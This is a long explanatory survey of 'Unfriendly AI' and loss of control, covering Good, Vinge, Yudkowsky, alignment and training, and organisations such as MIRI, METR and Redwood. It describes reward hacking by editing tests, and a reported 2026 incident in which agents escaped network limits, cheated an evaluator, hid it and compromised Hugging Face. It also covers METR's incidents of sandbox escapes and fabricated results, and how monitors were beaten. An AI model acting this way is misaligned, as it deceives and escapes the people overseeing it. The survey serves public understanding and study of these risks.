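# Unfriendly AI: the fear of autonomous systems overpowering human control, the organisations built around it, and their critics

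## What "unfriendly AI" means and where the idea came from

Unfriendly AI means artificial intelligence that is powerful enough to affect the whole world and whose goals do not include human welfare. It is the opposite of "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for a powerful AI whose effects on people are reliably good. Both terms refer to an AI's goals and effects rather than its manner, and most people who fear Unfriendly AI expect it to be indifferent to humans rather than hate them. The fear is older than any of the terms for it. Researchers now seldom use "Friendly" or "Unfriendly" and instead speak of "misalignment" when a system pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend, and of "loss of control" when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it.

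I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the core argument in a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not dwell on this condition. He favoured the project, and his essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.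 James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, late in life, suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up the condition in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered whether people could control such a machine by locking it up and letting it talk only to its keepers. He asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, with keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The argument assumes that a machine would want to get out, as a human prisoner naturally would, and that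 assumption needs its own justification.

### "Friendly" as a technical term

Yudkowsky tried to eliminate such assumptions in a near-book-length text that the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit he had helped to found, published in June 2001. He defined Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in all systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including those far beyond the human level. He therefore concluded that a designer may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since a system that keeps improving will outgrow either. The designer should also assume, to be cautious, that nobody can constrain the AI by force. Under that assumption, Vinge's cell is useless even as a plan, and the designer can only try to get the system's goals right.

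Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, which did not require copying human friendship instincts into the machine. He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of what that behaviour is, and he tried to reduce the disagreement by separating values from facts. In his example, factions on a planet fight over whether to drive on the left or the right. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller sends the cars to whichever side has fewer. This approach is not much help when the factions have no such shared value. His shorthand for the content of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant as an explanation for other humans, not a specification for a machine.

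He counted Hollywood's murderous computers as "unFriendly", but he also spent a long chapter arguing that they are misleading. In his view, selfishness and the urge to retaliate come from evolution, and an engineered mind has no reason to have them unless someone puts them in. In his example of how an AI could cause harm, someone asks a very capable AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computers to get more computing power, killing everyone. It doesn't dislike people, but its goal doesn't mention them and they are in the way.

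Yudkowsky credited this example to an imagined sceptic and replied that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the outcome is unfriendly. He argued that people therefore already have the standard, and that designers who could build an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises. He was more hopeful in 2001 than he later became. His reply doesn't address the possibility that a system might understand what people would object to without being guided by that understanding.

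His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), published in a volume on global catastrophic risks, brought the argument to academic readers. Its best-known line, again about indifference, is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. That line rests on two claims, later named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

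The chapter also distinguished two ways for well-meaning designers to fail. In a philosophical failure, they build what they set out to build, and it turns out to be bad for people. In a technical failure, the system does not do what they thought they had built it to do. Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story, which he flagged as possibly apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program did well on the researchers' pictures but failed on new ones, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the program had learned to tell cloud from sun. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a better-documented case in which a model for chest X-rays predicted disease from the hospital's watermark on the image rather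 than the patient's anatomy.

### Training, reward and agents

The tank story fits present-day AI better than most of *Creating Friendly AI* does. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 as though programmers would deliberately build a goal system part by part. Developers now set up a training process instead, and any goals the system has result from that process.

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program compares those probabilities with real text. CSET illustrates this with a line from *Hamlet*. Suppose the model receives "to be or not to" and puts a high probability on "the". A formula called the loss function then returns a large number, and the program adjusts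 the weights to make "the" less likely and "be" more likely. After a vast number of such corrections, the model predicts text very well, but it still does a poor job of refusing harmful requests and has not learned to work through problems step by step.

Post-training deals with those gaps. Developers now rate the quality of a whole answer with a number, called the reward. Sometimes the rating comes from people. In CSET's example, a model complies with a request for hate speech, a person marks the response as bad, and the resulting update makes such responses less likely. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, developers commonly train a second model to predict them and let it do most of the grading. For mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can assign the reward by checking the final answer or running the code against tests.

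One common version of the procedure goes roughly like this. The model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Three pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and five fail and get 0, so the average is 3/8. The training program then makes every token in the three successful attempts somewhat more likely in future and every token in the five failures somewhat less likely. In symbols, the change in the weights is proportional to

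Σ (r − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt),

where r is the reward of an attempt, r̄ is the average reward, p(attempt) is the probability the model gave to producing that attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more probable.

In the formula, only r reflects the quality of an attempt. If the model passes the tests, r is 1 whether it solved the problem or found the test file and edited the tests, and the update strengthens either behaviour equally. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking. Developers can look for such cases, but they can penalise only the ones they notice.

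"Reward" is a slightly misleading word here, because it refers to a number in a separate program that changes the model afterwards. That number need never appear in the text the model reads. After a lot of this training, a model might pursue high scores, the tasks themselves, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal, and the formula does not determine which. The formula does make side effects easy to explain, and CSET mentions two from OpenAI's models. In April 2025, changes in post-training made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and the company had to withdraw the new version and revise the training objective. In April 2026, two post-training processes compounded each other and left GPT models with a strange preoccupation with goblins.

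A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by putting it inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code to run. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This loop runs until the model outputs that the task is finished or something interrupts it. CSET judges that the scaffold can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the model does. A chatbot's mistakes stay in the conversation, but as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes, an agent may have access to email, a browser and other software, so an error or an attempt to get round a restriction can have effects elsewhere.

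### From Friendliness to alignment

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. From about 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others called this problem "value alignment", soon shortened to "alignment". Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is the standard statement of it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the book's central claim is that the hard part of advanced AI is getting the machine's objectives to match human values, not the intelligence itself.

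"Misaligned" covers far more cases than "unfriendly", which only made sense for a machine that could have a large effect on the world. A sycophantic chatbot is already misaligned in a small way, and researchers can run experiments on it. This is probably the main reason the newer term replaced the older one. But the newer term dropped the reference to humanity's good. Alignment is a relation between a system and somebody's intentions, and writers differ on whether those intentions are the developer's, the user's or society's. An AI that faithfully carries out a swindler's plan is aligned with the swindler, but Yudkowsky would not have called it Friendly. So a company that reports its model is well aligned is making a narrower claim than if it had called the model Friendly in the 2001 sense.

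Misalignment is also different from ordinary error. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, distinguished the two in a September 2026 brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads the request, and making it more competent usually helps. When a capable system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, more competence does not help and can make things worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. This is the old argument about Unfriendly AI, but without the assumption of superintelligence.

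Even a perfectly aligned system could leave people with very little control, which is one reason to have a separate term for losing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out in 2020, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because the exercise would be good for him. The passenger decides less at each step as the car does more to anticipate what he wants or needs.

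### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" describes a situation people are in, whereas "unfriendly" and "misaligned" describe a system. That shift lets engineers and governments discuss the danger without first agreeing on what a machine's goals are, or whether it has any. It has also produced many definitions. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", but companies still use it. Chin and colleagues note that xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk, the other being malicious use, and that Meta's safety policy ties it to failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems.

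The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the plainest definition of loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own, and sets no minimum damage or duration. The definition in the International AI Safety Report is stricter. As quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, it requires that systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

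These definitions lead to different conclusions about the incident that prompted the panel's brief. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Russell says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. Under the Safety Report's definition, however, the incident was not a loss of control, because people stopped the agents.

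The UN wording is harder to apply because it depends on what "reliably" means. According to the Hindustan Times, the intruders were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own on 19 July. People can't stop an intrusion they haven't noticed, but failing to notice it is not quite the same as being unable to stop it. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. The panel added that halting this incident is no assurance about more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

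Earlier writers treated loss of control as a single threshold, with people either in control or doomed. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed grades instead, which *Signals in the Noise* sets out. A Deviation causes harm below the level of national consequences. A Bounded Loss of Control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain. A Strict Loss of Control is maximally severe and permanent. The summer's events look like a Deviation on that scale. The grades make it possible to take them seriously without treating them as a catastrophe.

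The Safety Report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, the AI system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they have come to trust the systems a great deal, until meaningful oversight is no longer practical. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a quick, overt takeover and a slow accumulation of vulnerabilities that ends at a trigger point. The idea of active loss comes directly from Unfriendly AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* covers only active loss in which a system seeks power without any human intending it, arguing that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Passive loss can happen even if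 no system has a misaligned goal and each does exactly what its user asked.

Chin and colleagues think most of this literature starts in the wrong place. Writers define the loss of control without saying what control is, and they mostly mean control over the AI. What people care about, on their account, is getting what they need, and a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a good harvest. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. They then list four requirements:

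- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the various parts of the system must be sufficiently aligned with each other and with the overall goal.

Each requirement can fail separately, and an AI can contribute to the failure without gaining control of anything. If software that schedules a city's food deliveries breaks down badly enough, the city has lost control of its food supply, even though no machine has taken it over. The definition also makes control relative to a person and a level, so a company may control a product while its customers have lost control of something they care about. It handles passive loss better than the UN wording because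 it counts people as having lost something when they could in principle switch a system off but can no longer get what they want from the institutions around it.

Chin and colleagues' definition is broad. They accept that, under it, the potential for loss of control has long existed, at levels of AI far below superintelligence. The definition explains well what is at stake, but it applies too often to tell a government when to intervene. Something closer to Apollo's grades would be more useful for that. Any wording that makes the AI system the main actor also faces a political objection. Two months before the brief on OpenAI, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report avoids mentioning the humans involved, although the same report names design and deployment decisions as the primary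 drivers of harm. In the OpenAI case, people chose the evaluation, the network restrictions and the monitoring, and the panel's initial view is that they had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

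## The organisations formed around the concern

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the oldest organisation devoted to Unfriendly AI, started out trying to make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring greater-than-human morality. If that were true, building AI sooner could only help. Yudkowsky dropped the assumption, which the orthogonality thesis more or less denies, once he looked into what he called the Friendly AI problem.

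The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI places Yudkowsky's change of mind between 2000 and 2003, while some histories date it to 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley. *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001, so the earlier dates are probably correct for the change in his thinking.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly tried to build a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, morality and AI, which led to LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's debate still takes place. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main activity, working on questions such as how a machine should reason about its own decisions, or when it should trust a more capable successor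 it has designed. In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to think that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this push had "largely failed".

Bourgon gives two reasons for what MIRI did next. MIRI had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low base. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated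 probability of a doomsday outcome.

So in 2023 MIRI made it its first objective to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that objective, and research became a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the halt should last "for a very long time". Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. The colleague thought technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

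MIRI now has a communications team of about seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The team spent most of 2025 on the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI also has a governance team, which has drafted an international agreement, and still does a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, which is typical for it since 2019, and budgeted roughly $8 million for 2026. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target from about 350 donors and a matching grant. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor later gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, which roughly tripled the institute's reserves. MIRI has since launched a news and analysis channel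 called AI StopWatch.

### The university centres

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in November 2005. Three years earlier he had defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The institute studied such risks in general, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first long academic treatment of the argument about AI. FHI researchers also contributed to the early ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of this field's donors and staff have come from that movement. FHI's AI governance group became an independent organisation in 2021.

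Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, two years after Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million, much of it conditional on hiring. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* adds that the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, wrote in a final report of "gradual suffocation" by the Faculty, as quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*.

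These accounts all come from the institute's side. Some press coverage also mentioned a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023 and for which he apologised. The freeze came more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have started the trouble, though it may have made the institute harder to defend. The closure does not seem to have been a judgement on the arguments about AI.

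Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has lasted longer. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, started it in 2012. Price traced the idea to a taxi ride in Copenhagen, when Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The centre covers biological and environmental risks as well as AI. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its work is closer to ordinary computer science. Its best-known idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, which gives the machine a reason to accept correction. It has also trained people who went on to work at other organisations in the field.

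### Donors and campaigns

A few people who made fortunes in technology have paid for most of this. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which provided the matching grant for MIRI's fundraiser. A field with so few large donors can lose a lot of funding when one of them changes his mind. MIRI noted that its strategy had changed since its last public fundraiser, and that it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work.

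The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. The institute makes grants, grades AI companies on their safety practices and lobbies governments. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated other cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

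Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. It does technical research and gives other researchers computing time, but most people know it for the one-sentence statement on extinction that the company heads signed in 2023. Hendrycks has also advised Musk's company xAI for a salary of one dollar.

ControlAI and PauseAI, both founded in 2023, are purely campaign groups. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti runs from London, concentrates on briefing legislators and asking them to support binding rules on superintelligence. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in spring 2023. It relies on volunteers and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Like MIRI, both groups want development of the most powerful systems to stop, but they put far less effort than MIRI into the theory of why a system would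 be dangerous.

### Testers and forecasters

A different kind of organisation emerged to test AI models once they were available. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center in 2021. The center works mainly on theory, but Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built a team there that tested what models could do. That team examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. It became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023.

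METR describes its job as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its funding has grown quickly. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative within TED, raised about $38 million for a joint evaluation effort by METR and the RAND research institute, and *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, nearly nine times MIRI's annual budget. The cost of technical staff explains some of the difference, but donors also seem more willing to fund measurements than warnings.

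Redwood Research, another Berkeley non-profit, founded in 2021, works on what it calls AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be trying to get round its developers and look for ways to stop it from succeeding. One is to have a weaker but more trusted model check the stronger one's output. This approach doesn't require anyone to determine the model's goals, so it appeals to people who doubt that alignment research will finish in time. Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues started in London in 2023, tests whether a model will deceive people when it is given a goal and a situation in which deception would serve that goal.

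These groups share people as well as subjects. Ryan Greenblatt, who became known for his work at Redwood, is now listed among METR's technical staff, as is Ajeya Cotra, who used to analyse AI risk for Open Philanthropy. An outsider could reasonably worry that four organisations in agreement represent fewer than four independent opinions.

Forecasters try to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He founded the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario "AI 2027". Epoch AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, collects data on computing power, benchmarks and data centres, and people with very different expectations use it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch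 doesn't campaign, though its largest donor is also one of the main funders of work on AI risk.

### Governments and the United Nations

Governments began to set up their own institutes in 2023. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute around its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the United States set one up within its standards agency, NIST. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The changes reflected more interest in cyberattacks and weapons and, in the American case, a new administration's dislike of regulation.

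A body that can test a model may not have the power to stop it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, considers the European Union furthest ahead because the EU AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI (the most capable models) on 2 August 2026. The American and British institutes have relied mainly on agreements with the companies.

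Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025, and the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident made loss of control a subject for an official scientific body. The older organisations stayed involved in this process. In late 2025 Bourgon was invited to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a MIRI researcher was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names Tegmark, Cotra and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as the speakers for a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony two weeks later.

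### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In November 2025 METR was still planning to start tracking unintended behaviour systematically, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). In February and March 2026 it carried out an assessment across four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results in its Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how its staff used them.

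METR assessed whether agents working inside the companies, where a model may have access to valuable code and computers months before the public sees it, could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) breaks this into three questions: what the agents could do, whether they would try something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them.

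METR tested the agents' capabilities with four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. The agents did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good sense of what an adversary would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

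For the second part, METR collected real incidents from published reports, companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own evaluations, instead of relying on invented tests of character. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, including cases where agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), gave themselves extra permissions, made up results or hid what they had done. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. A list of incidents can show that a behaviour happens, but it is a poor guide to how often, since companies can report only the incidents they notice.

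The third part depended most on access. Models usually write out their reasoning before answering hard problems, and a monitor can read that text. METR obtained information about the models' architecture showing that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. An outsider could not have established this. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable, which METR had to take largely on trust.

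One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model and trying to beat some of the company's monitoring systems. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes, while a model would have had to plan in text that the monitors could read. METR judged that monitors would have caught the same attacks almost immediately if they had covered the notes, so it expected current models to find such attacks very hard. This conclusion holds only while models need to write their plans down.

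METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

In the OpenAI incident, which followed that summer, agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Their conduct matched the pattern in the 44 cases, although the incident doesn't quite fit METR's definition because OpenAI had started the agents itself. The Decoder reports that the break-in took roughly 17,600 automated actions, and OpenAI was slow to notice it. METR's reassurance had covered what agents could hide from a company that was looking for them, so it offered much less comfort about a company that wasn't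 looking yet.

METR considers this kind of periodic, company-wide assessment more promising than the usual practice of testing each model just before its release. It carried out a second one between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Money and staff for the companies

Some of the harshest criticism of this movement comes from within it. These critics say that people who feared advanced AI helped create the companies now racing to build it, and much of the history is undisputed. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and both Thiel and Tallinn became early investors in the company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. When former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn led the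 first investment round of $124 million and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, invested about $500 million of his cryptocurrency companies' money in Anthropic in 2022, before those companies collapsed because of fraud.

People moved as well as money. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and Evan Hubinger went there from MIRI. Anthropic probably employs several dozen people with years of experience in technical safety research, far more than METR does, and many of them hold shares in the company whose risks they help to assess. In the other direction, Christiano, Barnes and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI before setting up organisations to study or criticise companies like it.

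Critics at MIRI reject the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Effective altruists had an unusual combination of beliefs and resources, so it isn't obvious who would have taken their place. The critics add that engineers in other fields have to show that what they build is safe, whereas AI companies proceed unless somebody can prove that it isn't.

Defenders answer that the race would have gone ahead without these people, among companies with less interest in alignment and no executives warning lawmakers about the danger. They also doubt that a delay would have helped much. They think what matters is how well prepared people are when dangerous systems arrive, and that a few extra years when nobody was paying attention would have added little preparation. MIRI's own history gives this some support, since Bourgon credits the release of ChatGPT with making politicians willing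 to listen. Some defenders make the same charge against MIRI, saying it introduced DeepMind to its funders and did as much as anyone to excite Silicon Valley about superintelligence. Others who disagree with MIRI on most things find that unfair.

The charge is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI raised in donations, but those early gifts hardly mattered financially after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Anthropic's first funding round depended on donors and investors from this movement. Neither side has evidence that could settle whether the world would now be safer without Anthropic.

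### Who decides what the testers see

METR's position raises a narrower worry, because AI companies give it large amounts of free model use and decide whether it gets access to an unreleased model. It takes no money from these companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group acknowledged that its early testing had been informal and that it had no formal arrangements or commitments guaranteeing it access.

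METR depends on developers for most of its model evaluations. Its own list has fifteen reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can work without permission on open models, or on others after release, but it needs an invitation to examine what a company is using internally, where METR thinks much of the danger lies. Companies also need to trust the evaluator with secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

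METR's reviews of company documents mostly don't suggest that dependence has made it timid. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample and coarse questions, and that the overall argument missed a way in which AI research could speed up substantially. Anthropic had METR review two sections of its next risk report that autumn, and in October METR also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company. METR has therefore kept its access to Anthropic so far despite its harsh criticism. This is weaker evidence of what would happen after a finding that threatened a product launch, and METR has conceded that the methods it used in a 2025 review would not hold up against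 a developer trying to game them.

The investigation of the OpenAI incident made the problem public. In July 2026 METR said outside investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment. METR and Redwood carried it out, and METR itself calls it brief. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that important questions remained unanswered. It also reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer had limited a crash investigation in this way.

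OpenAI did let the investigators in, and afterwards a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But a company that can set the scope of an inquiry can also exclude the most damaging questions, however honest the investigators are. Fortune wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. METR's expertise would still be useful to such a regulator, and METR already has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

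## The view that takeover is the default outcome

MIRI wants governments to halt AI development because its leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI's leaders think AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them, will happen unless somebody first solves a problem that nobody is close to solving. In their view, it wouldn't take a malicious programmer or an unusually careless company.

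Yudkowsky and Soares put this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. Much of the book consists of parables, and one of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, so a reader has to dig the premises out. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) goes through the chapters in turn. With some help from MIRI's earlier papers, the argument comes out roughly like this:

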